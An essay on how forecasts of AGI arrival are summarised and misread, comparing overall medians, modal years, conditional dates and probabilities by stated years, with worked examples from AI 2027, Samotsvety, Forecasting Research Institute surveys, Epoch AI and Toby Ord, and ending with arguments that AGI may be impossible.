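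Many choices today don't require settling what to think in 2061, as a defender of the median could point out. But forecasts with the same median can also disagree about earlier years. A median of 2052 is compatible with either a 2% or a 30% chance by 2036. Cotra told Filan that the forecast that mattered to Open Philanthropy was whether there was a serious chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, and the working threshold was 10% by 2036. Above that threshold, the foundation would spend more on AI risk and could aim the money at the companies and types of model that existed. If arrival had looked plausible only in 40 to 80 years, slower investments, such as working with high school students, would have become more attractive.

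Readers may also think the date means they are safe until then. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported Cotra's revision on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A commenter, Yonatan Cale, suggested adding "median" and the 15% chance by 2030 to the title so that people wouldn't think "we're ok until 2040". Toby Ord, a philosopher, gave Wiblin a median of 2038 and added "we don't know".

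Some forecasts have no specific median date. Of the five models that Epoch AI reviewed, three put the probability of AGI by 2100 far below 50%: Davidson's at 20%, a model that extrapolates the historical rate of important insights in AI at 15%, and one based on past jumps in the growth of the world economy at 21%. Epoch AI lists their medians as ">2100" or ">3000". An entry of ">2100" could describe a forecast that gives AGI a 49% chance by 2100 or one that gives it 1%. Reporting the probability of arrival by 2100 would distinguish the two, but then the summary no longer relies on the median alone.

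### AI 2027 and the most likely year

A reader who hears a single year may also assume that it is the most likely year, or mode. In forecasts with a long right tail, the mode usually comes well before the median. The invented forecast has a median of 2060, but it gives each year from 2028 to 2035 a 2.5% chance, more than any later year. The mode also doesn't reflect the probability of "never". If the forecaster raises "never" from 20% to 50%, every year becomes less likely by the same proportion. The median moves to 2500, but 2028 to 2035 remain the most likely years.

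This distinction caused public confusion over *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when he began the first draft and 2028 by publication. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his modal prediction and changing it would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031 for AGI at the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that basically everyone on the team regarded the scenario's timing as one of the most likely, or close to it.

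Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would probably arrive by 2027. When the authors published later dates, several newspapers reported a retreat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the original forecast was that an intelligence explosion "would likely occur by 2027", and also called 2027 a "central estimate". The first phrase implies a probability above 50% and the second normally means a median, and neither description fits the original forecast.

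The AI Futures Project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists articles that compared the old mode with a new median or with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI in January 2026 was December 2030. This was about two and a half years later than his old median, but more than three years later than the old mode of 2027. Some articles also presented the default forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, when it used the inputs of Lifland, whose median was January 2035. The project admits that it hadn't displayed the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

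Another problem with the default forecast was that it came from setting every input in the model to its median. The resulting date can differ a lot from the median of the model's full range of results. Suppose AGI needs three ingredients, each with an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2040. Setting each ingredient's date to its median gives AGI in 2040, but the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. A single run also can't show how many other runs never reach AGI.

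An advocate of the median could fairly cite this episode as support, because the confusion came from mixing three different statistics, and always quoting the overall median would have prevented it. The past medians in AI Futures Project's post also make changes of mind easy to follow. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then moved later again from February 2025. But this record still needs care, because the 2070 figure is reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040, and his 2030 figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return" rather than for AGI.

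Even with a correct median, readers would not have seen how wide the forecasts were. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, were 2027 and 2195. Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Because both 90th percentiles are actual dates, each forecaster must give "never" a probability of at most 10%, which readers could not have learned from the medians alone.

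The medians have moved again since then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made both authors' median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. The forecasts in the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments or companies might choose. Comparing their medians with the January ones would again mix two different statistics.

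## The view that "whether" and "when" should be reported separately

Two forecasters can share a median while one is sure that AGI is coming and the other doubts it. Reporting both the probability that AGI arrives and the median date if it does would show this difference. For the invented forecast, these are 80% and 2045.

People also disagree about the two numbers for different reasons. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive tend to concern physical limits, permanent bans and catastrophes, while disagreements about when tend to concern the price of computing, the pace of new algorithms and investors' willingness to keep paying. An overall median mixes these together. Suppose the invented forecaster becomes convinced that nothing can stop AGI for good. Her overall median drops from 2060 to 2045, and an observer who saw only the medians might think she had learned something about the speed of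 progress.

Medians can also hide the doubts of real forecasters. The forecasting group Samotsvety has a track record mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Samotsvety (2023) published answers from eight forecasters about an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test. In this test, the judges try hard to identify the AI, and the human competitor has top-5% general knowledge and can consult experts.

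| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2100 | Median year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 78% | 2034 | none |
| F6 | 40% | 80% | 2035 | none |
| F5 | 35% | 91% | 2037 | 2075 |
| F7 | 33% | 80% | 2037 | 2250 |
| F3 | 28% | 87% | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 93% | 2039 | 2088 |
| F8 | 20% | 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 67% | 2060 | 2250 |

F1 and F6 have the earliest medians, but they are also the only two with no year by which they consider AGI 90% likely. Both put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80% to 90%, because a catastrophe might come first. F6 added that this risk rises as people use more advanced AI, for example in commanding nuclear weapons. A list of medians would make these two look like the forecasters most confident that AGI will arrive.

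Samotsvety's summary gives 2164 as the group's average 90% year. That is the average of the six years in the last column, so it leaves out the two people who thought there was no such year.

### The panel survey of April and May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about "whether" and "when" separately. Its panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records from earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

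- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

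Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between 2050 and 2065 reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, so the overall median is seven or eight years later than the 2050 the institute reported. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape but runs three years earlier, their overall median is 2054 or 2055. Reporting the two answers separately shows that the groups agree about whether AGI will arrive this century and differ slightly about when.

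Separate reporting also lets readers update one answer without changing the other. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI model would complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Someone who concludes that the experts underestimate the pace of progress could move all their conditional dates five years earlier and keep the 80% chance that AGI ever arrives. The overall median would then be 2052 or 2053.

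These overall figures are only estimates, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the probability that AGI ever arrives at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 20%, 70% and 50%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall probabilities of arrival by 2050 are 19%, 56% and 20%, with a median of 20%. If the first and third panelists swapped their answers to the second question, the medians for the two questions would stay the same, but the median overall probability would be 47.5%. Multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median would avoid the problem.

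The 80% is also a forecast of what panelists will agree on. An expert might be 95% sure that such a system will exist by 2100 but answer 80% because she suspects her colleagues will still disagree about one or two occupations. The dates could also be late, since panelists may take years to agree after the system appears.

An earlier question of this kind caused a more serious problem. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, compared this to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should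 answer about 0%, so neither answer is the person's probability of an eruption. The institute corrected its report. Its 2026 question asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the 80% is a probability, though it is about what people will think.

The definition is also uncertain. The post's main text gives the two criteria above, but a footnote describes the forecast as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is stricter because the system must beat the best person, not just the 90th percentile. It is also looser, because it covers "the vast majority" of tasks instead of 90% of the tasks in every occupation and sets no limit on cost. Two people quoting the same 2050 forecast could therefore mean different milestones.

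### Arrival at any date, by 2100, or before a catastrophe

A forecaster who reports "the median date if AGI arrives" needs to say what the "if" covers. It might mean arrival at any date, or arrival before a horizon such as 2100. Some forecasters assume only that no catastrophe or major disruption comes first, in which case AGI might still never arrive for other reasons. If half of the 20% for "never" in the invented forecast comes from catastrophes that strike before AGI, that forecast has four different medians, one unconditional and one for each of these three conditions.

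| Condition | Probability that the condition holds | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2060 |
| No catastrophe comes before AGI | 90% | 2053 |
| AGI arrives at some date | 80% | 2045 |
| AGI arrives by the end of 2100 | 64% | 2041 |

The panel survey used a cutoff date, so its 80% reflects both "whether" and "when". Someone certain that AGI will arrive in the 2100s would have to answer 0%, the same as someone who thinks it impossible.

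Assumptions about catastrophe are easier to overlook, because they often appear only in the instructions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from about 2012 in which respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". They chose the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or ticked a box marked "never". The medians for all respondents were 2022, 2040 and 2075. A respondent who thought there was a 30% chance that a war would end AI research for good could still have chosen 2075 as her 90% year, because she had to answer as if no such war would happen.

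In 2022, eleven Samotsvety forecasters gave a combined 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, and a combined 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without that assumption. The highest individual answers were 99.5% with the assumption and 80% without it. Some of the eight-point gap between the combined forecasts may come from definitions rather than the risk of catastrophe, because the two questions named different milestones.

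The group's average for AGI by 2100 was again 81% in January 2023, but the two 81% figures are not directly comparable. The notes from F1 and F6 show that they had counted catastrophes this time, and Samotsvety itself compared the new figure with the old 73%, so the forecast had risen.

Disruptions short of catastrophe also affect these forecasts. Samotsvety noted that its 31% chance of AGI by 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and that AGI by 2030 would be "roughly 20% more likely" if China did neither. If that 20% is a relative increase, the chance rises to about 37%.

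There are also two ways to assume that no catastrophe comes first, and they give different dates. A forecaster can discard the futures in which a catastrophe beats AGI and look at the rest, as in the table above. Or she can imagine a world in which catastrophes cannot happen. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard of 3% a year, catastrophe has a constant hazard of 1% a year, and a catastrophe ends AI research for good. The chance that AGI comes first is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Then:

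- median wait among the futures in which AGI comes first: ln 2 / 0.04 = 17.3 years
- median wait if catastrophes could not happen: ln 2 / 0.03 = 23.1 years
- overall median wait: 27.5 years, from 0.75 × (1 − exp(−0.04t)) = 0.5.

The wait of 17.3 years is the shortest because catastrophes tend to remove the futures in which AGI would have taken a long time. Someone told to assume no disruption will probably imagine a world without catastrophes and answer 23.1 years. If a reader multiplies that person's curve by the 75% chance of arrival, the overall median is 36.6 years, which is nine years too late. The probability and the curve can be multiplied only if both are based on the same condition, interpreted in the same way.

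The example also weakens the claim that "whether" and "when" are separate disagreements. If technical progress turns out to be harder and the hazard of AGI falls from 3% to 1% a year, the chance that AGI ever arrives falls from 75% to 50%. The yearly risk of catastrophe is the same, but there is more time for one to happen before AGI arrives.

Many disruptions would delay AGI without preventing it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes war, pandemic and economic depression as a separate factor in its estimate, on the grounds that any of them could set progress back by years. In its forecast, if AGI does arrive by 2043, it more likely than not arrives in the last five years or so, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. A war that delays AGI by five years could change the answer to "will AGI arrive by 2043?" from yes to no, while the answer to "will it ever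 arrive?" might stay the same. Reporting separate numbers for "whether" and "when" makes disagreements easier to find, but one belief about war can still affect both numbers.

### Conditions lost in retelling

The main practical objection to conditional dates is that people repeat the date and drop the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its own post, where the heading above the AGI results mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and the condition appears only in the text below. Most readers of the heading would think that the experts gave AGI a 50% chance by 2050, but the two answers together imply about 40%.

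*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) similarly omits the condition when it cites the Metaculus question "Conditional date of Artificial General Intelligence" as evidence about when AGI will come. The citation, in a footnote, gives the question's title and quotes it as asking when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The title of Metaculus's ordinary AGI question uses the same words, so a reader could easily treat the two as the same forecast. The ordinary question had a median of 8 November 2030 in a 2026 copy of the site's question list. Even a reader who noticed the word "conditional" would not know whether the date assumed arrival before some year, the absence of a catastrophe, or something else.

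Dropping any of the conditions in the table above makes AGI seem closer than the forecaster believes, and the more the forecaster doubts that AGI will ever arrive, the larger the error. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 30% chance of ever arriving, with a median of 2040 if it does, while a believer gives 95% and 2050. Quoting these dates without their conditions makes the sceptic seem to expect AGI ten years earlier than the believer. But the sceptic gives AGI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2040 and has no overall median.

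Defenders of separate reporting can reply that the overall median leaves out even more. A median of "2057 or 2058" doesn't show that the experts' answers left a 20% chance of no agreement on AGI before 2100. The sceptic's overall median is "never", which hides a 15% chance of AGI by 2040 that a government might want to prepare for. Separate figures for "whether" and "when" describe both the sceptic's forecast and the believer's.

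That reply works when readers see both numbers. If they will see only one date, the overall median is safer, because readers will assume that AGI has an even chance of arriving by that year, which is what the overall median means. A conditional date should appear only in the same sentence as its probability. Careful wording can also keep the condition in place. Another Metaculus question is worded "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", and nobody can drop that condition without rewriting the question. The panel's result of "80%, and 2050 if it happens" can also be restated without a condition, as roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100.

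## The view that forecasts should give probabilities for stated years

A forecast such as "40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100" gives a few points on the cumulative curve. The invented forecast gives 7.5% by 2030, 43% by 2050 and 64% by 2100.

These probabilities already account for the possibility that AGI never arrives, so people repeating them have no "if AGI arrives" condition to omit. Subtracting the last figure from 100% gives a 36% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. Any forecaster can also give such probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of ever arriving has no overall median arrival year, but she can still say how likely it is to arrive by 2050.

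Readers can calculate more from probabilities for stated years than from a median. In the invented forecast, AGI has a 36% chance of arriving between the end of 2030 and the end of 2050. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2050 is 35.8/92.5, or 39%. Readers could not work out either number from the median of 2060 alone.

Anyone can also score a probability for a stated year once that year has passed. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the invented forecaster scores about 0.006, and someone who gave a 50% chance of arrival by then scores 0.25. A median alone can't be usefully scored this way, because it gives a 50% probability by the median year, which scores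 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived. One person's scores for 2030, 2035 and 2040 would still be weak evidence of skill, since they all depend on when a single event occurs.

### Ten forecasts in one table

Epoch AI used this format in its 2023 literature review and had not changed the figures by June 2026. The last column below is 100% minus the figure for 2100.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Later or never |
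|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | Affordable computation for training transformative AI | 8% | 47% | 78% | 22% |
| Davidson's model | AGI | 6% | 11% | 20% | 80% |
| Insights model | The discoveries that AI requires | 4% | 8% | 15% | 85% |
| Brain-copying model | A detailed simulation of a human brain | 1% | 25% | 88% | 12% |
| Economic growth model | A jump to a far more productive economy | 3% | 8% | 21% | 79% |
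| 2022 survey of AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 12% | 40% | 74% | 26% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | AGI, by Metaculus's criteria | 29% | 63% | 83% | 17% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | An AI that passes a demanding Turing test | 28% | 60% | 89% | 11% |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% | 60% | 97% | 3% |
| Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 24% | 44% | 67% | 33% |

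The table gives numerical probabilities for the three models whose medians Epoch AI could list only as ">2100" or ">3000". It also shows where forecasts cross. The growth model gives a higher chance than the brain-copying model by 2030 but a far lower one by 2100.

But Epoch AI warns that the ten rows cover different questions. For example, the 12% left over in the brain-copying row reflects doubt about copying brains, and transformative AI could arrive even if no one ever copies one.

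Some of the figures also come from Epoch AI rather than the forecaster. Karnofsky wrote that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the last two figures and ignored the one for 2036. The 24% chance by 2030 comes from that curve, which reaches 10% in 2024. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, it would be unfair to count the 24% against Karnofsky.

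The same kind of fitting also changed the leftover probability, which is supposed to be this format's main advantage. Samotsvety had published an 81% chance of AGI by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers, combined the curves and got 89%, which reduced the share for "later or never" from 19% to 11%. This is probably partly because gamma curves assign no probability to "never".

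### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting in teams, with incentives for accuracy and for good written arguments. One question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by certain years that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the median answers.

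| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These figures are out of date, because the forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the institute's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and 80% by 2100. Their probability for the middle of the century has therefore about doubled, while the one for 2100 has risen by only about five points. Comparing medians alone would show a shift from about 2077 to 2054 or 2055, but would not show that the probability for 2100 had hardly changed. The comparison is only rough, because the two surveys had different participants and different milestones.

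Anyone can score the first column when 2030 ends. If Bostrom hasn't affirmed AGI by then, the superforecasters' 1% scores 0.0001 and the AI experts' 9% scores 0.008, which are almost the same. If he has, the scores are 0.98 and 0.83. An early deadline is therefore a serious test of these two groups only if AGI comes early.

Contradictions are also easy to find when people give probabilities for several years. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.8%. The survey defined this as any year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. It also asked about growth of that size by 2100, without calling it transformative AI, and the median was 3%. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070. If each person had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the median for 2100 would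 have been at least as high too. If the same 78 people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves.

### Ord's case for a range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Toby Ord argues that the evidence calls for "broad timelines", a wide range of years instead of a single one, rather than short or long timelines. Well-informed people still disagree widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord points out that when two experts disagree, each is the one who sees more clearly about half the time, so a narrow forecast gives too little weight to experts whose forecasts fall outside it.

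That is a reason to hold a wide forecast, however one reports it. Ord's argument about reporting starts from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave about a 10% chance of it not arriving by 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", whereas Kokotajlo meant that it could easily be next year or more than two decades away. Ord also thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a precise prediction.

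Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His milestone is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. He suggests that much of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of the same forecast. On his forecast, people who say that AI could transform the world within a few years are right, and so are those who say it will more likely take 10 to 20.

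When Ord discusses planning, though, he uses probabilities for stated periods. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The cumulative probabilities are 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. A government that prepared only for the most likely term, the next one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

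He treats his own career the same way. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He couldn't have calculated that from "3 to 100 years" alone.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, August 2026) quotes Ord as saying that the best single summary of when AGI will come is "We don't know". Ord saw that a minister might misuse this as permission to assume any date that some expert finds credible. He compared the minister to officials in a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. Doing both is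 sensible, but "we don't know" doesn't help the officials divide the budget between them. For that, they need at least a rough probability of an eruption within the year.

### Adamczewski's two years

Adamczewski recommends giving probabilities for two years, a format between a range and a table. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, he would report that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. He urges people not to report only the median year, because two points at least show that the forecast is spread over time.

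Where there is room, he would add how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. He admits that no expert answered a question about either year, so these numbers come from curves fitted to other answers.

With two points, readers can see changes that a single date would hide. Adamczewski combined the survey's questions about tasks and occupations, while most people had quoted only the results for tasks. A forum post reported his work under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. In line with the title, the 20% year was later than in the earlier curve for tasks (2048 instead of 2031), and so was the median (2073 instead of 2047), but the 80% year was earlier (2103 instead of 2110).

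For people who want something even simpler, he suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This simplifies too much. It omits the 20% chance of automation before 2048 and the 20% chance that it comes after 2103 or never, and a reader could easily take the two dates as limits.

### Ranges without an upper end

An 80% interval runs from the 10% year to the 90% year. For the invented forecast, it starts in 2031 and has no upper end, because there is no 90% year. Adamczewski's wording works with a higher probability of never, because the 80% year exists as long as that probability is at most 20%. The invented forecast barely meets that condition, with an 80% year of 2500.

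Real surveys have this problem too. By the earlier method, the 80% year for automating all occupations was 2843. It makes little sense to read that as a prediction about the twenty-ninth century. The same curve gives a probability of a little under 50% for 2100, which people can debate.

Forecasters have often thought least about the upper end of their range. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Ord, Wiblin worries that Kokotajlo's group has modelled rapid progress far more carefully than slow progress. By the time of that interview, Kokotajlo's 80% interval had become nine months to 14 years, so its upper end had moved from beyond 2050 to 2040. That shift makes his change of mind look more dramatic than a table of stated years would. His earlier probability of arrival by 2040 must have been between 76% and 90%, so the table's figure for 2040 would have risen by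 at most 14 points.

### Who chooses the years?

The weakness of giving probabilities for stated years is that someone has to choose the years. A campaigner for AI regulation could report that the tournament's AI experts gave AGI a 46% chance by 2050, while an opponent could report that they gave it only 9% by 2030, and both would be accurate. The choice of year also affects how much people seem to disagree. The probabilities given by the superforecasters and the wider group of experts differed by two percentage points for 2030, 25 for 2050 and about ten for 2100.

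Widely spaced years can also hide important detail. Two forecasters could both give 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, even though one puts almost all of the 40% in between on 2031 and the other on 2049. The usual years of 2030, 2050 and 2100 were reasonable when most medians were around the middle of the century. But Kokotajlo's median is around 2030, so these years skip most of the period in which he expects AGI to arrive.

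One way to choose the years is to take them from the decision, as Ord did with presidential terms and his book. For publications with many kinds of readers, a fixed list with more years in the near future would at least stop authors from picking the most dramatic year. Rounding also helps. Adamczewski says that changing 2048 to 2050 and 2103 to 2100 loses nothing of value, and his wording then becomes "20% by 2050 and 80% by 2100", which can be compared with other forecasts for those years. The format also matters when collecting forecasts, since people who give probabilities for fixed years tend to imply later arrival than people who give years for fixed probabilities.

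Dated probabilities can also depend on a hidden assumption. In the 2023 survey, the question about tasks instructed respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, but the question about occupations did not. Adamczewski's combined figures therefore mix answers given under different assumptions. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post, advises survey writers to state whether respondents should assume that no catastrophe comes before AGI.

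Ord raises a related problem in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He suspects that many forecasters estimate when people could build AGI rather than when they will. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that deliberate restraint, for example under a treaty, keeps AGI from arriving by 2040. If he is right, and if restraint is equally likely whether or not AGI could be built by then, a 70% chance that people could build AGI by 2040 implies at most a 63% chance that they will.

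Even when a forecast gives probabilities for stated years, the remaining probability combines late arrival with no arrival. Forecasters can separate the two by also giving the probability that AGI never arrives, as in "64% by 2100, 16% later, 20% never". Many would have to guess at the split, but readers would at least know what they guessed.

### What readers understand

No published experiment seems to have tested how the public or government officials understand AGI forecasts given as a year, a range or a probability by a date. Ord's claims about how people interpret forecasts are plausible, but he offers no data for them.

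The closest evidence comes from people who have repeated or misread forecasts. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* reports that its author first assumed the two years were an average. Newspapers made a similar mistake when they compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with later medians.

Academic authors also quote the survey's dates selectively. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted its dates for automating all tasks or all occupations. Six gave only the much earlier date for tasks, and one gave both.

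The survey after the 2022 tournament suggests that even trained forecasters do not treat words and numbers as equivalent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it "will arise within the next 50 years" (by the end of 2072). Among the experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years are unlikely to explain such large differences. The two questions may have used "AGI" in different senses, but some people probably also agree with "AGI will arise" when they think it less likely than not. If so, a journalist who turns "43% by 2050" into "experts expect AGI by 2050" may not notice that the meaning has changed.

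All of this is evidence against single years and loose wording, but it doesn't show that readers would do better with ranges or probabilities. Researchers could test that cheaply by giving three random groups the same forecast, each in one of the three formats, then asking everyone how likely AGI is by 2035 and whether the forecaster thinks it might never come.

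## How much probability belongs on "never"

The 20% for "never" in the invented forecast has no justification so far. A real forecaster would need one, and she could reach 20% in very different ways. She might think AGI is impossible, that civilization will collapse first, or that governments will ban it permanently. She might also expect people to abandon the definition or argue about it forever. Evidence about one possibility often has little bearing on the others, so she will probably do better to estimate each one separately than to guess the total.

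### AGI might be impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most developed case that AGI is impossible. Saba (2022) calls their argument perhaps the strongest anyone has made against human-level AI, in a review named after their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

Landgrebe and Smith made an early version of this argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, so nobody can write a program that implements such a model. Since AGI would have to be able to hold a human dialogue, they concluded that there can be no AGI. Chatbots have since made the claim about dialogue harder to accept, at least for everyday conversation.

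Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a broader version. They regard a human being as a complex system whose parts constantly interact, exchange energy with their surroundings and change their behaviour with context. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partially. Faster computers wouldn't help, because they would still lack an adequate model. Both men are materialists, so their argument doesn't assume that intelligence needs a soul.

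The technical part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as averaging over all possible cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which a player's wealth is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40% each round. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a cent left from each dollar.

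Machine learning, they argue, depends on averages that can fail in a similar way. Training selects a model f that has a small average error on n examples:

average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This average reliably predicts performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training examples. Human life keeps producing situations that don't, so a small training error doesn't guarantee good performance later. But this doesn't prove that the model will fail. People usually cope with new situations, even though they also have no guarantee that what they learned yesterday will work tomorrow.

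A common objection to "never" rests on David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one history of one brain and could not predict an open environment. The difficulty of measurement is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. The point about prediction is weaker, since people are intelligent without being able to predict an open environment.

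The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport raises what seems to me the central difficulty.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulating a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings, from simulating its behaviour, which only requires the same outputs for the same inputs. He argues that simulation is enough for AGI. It can also be imperfect, as long as its ability falls somewhere within the human range, just as a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He also objects that the book rules out only the kinds of mathematical model people know today. Showing that AGI is impossible would require proving that no other kind could exist, which the book doesn't do.

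In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle but say that people will never obtain the necessary models in practice. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. People may go on doing mathematics for thousands of years, so in a forecast with no final date, an obstacle that a mathematical revolution could remove is at least as much a reason to expect AGI very late as to expect it never.

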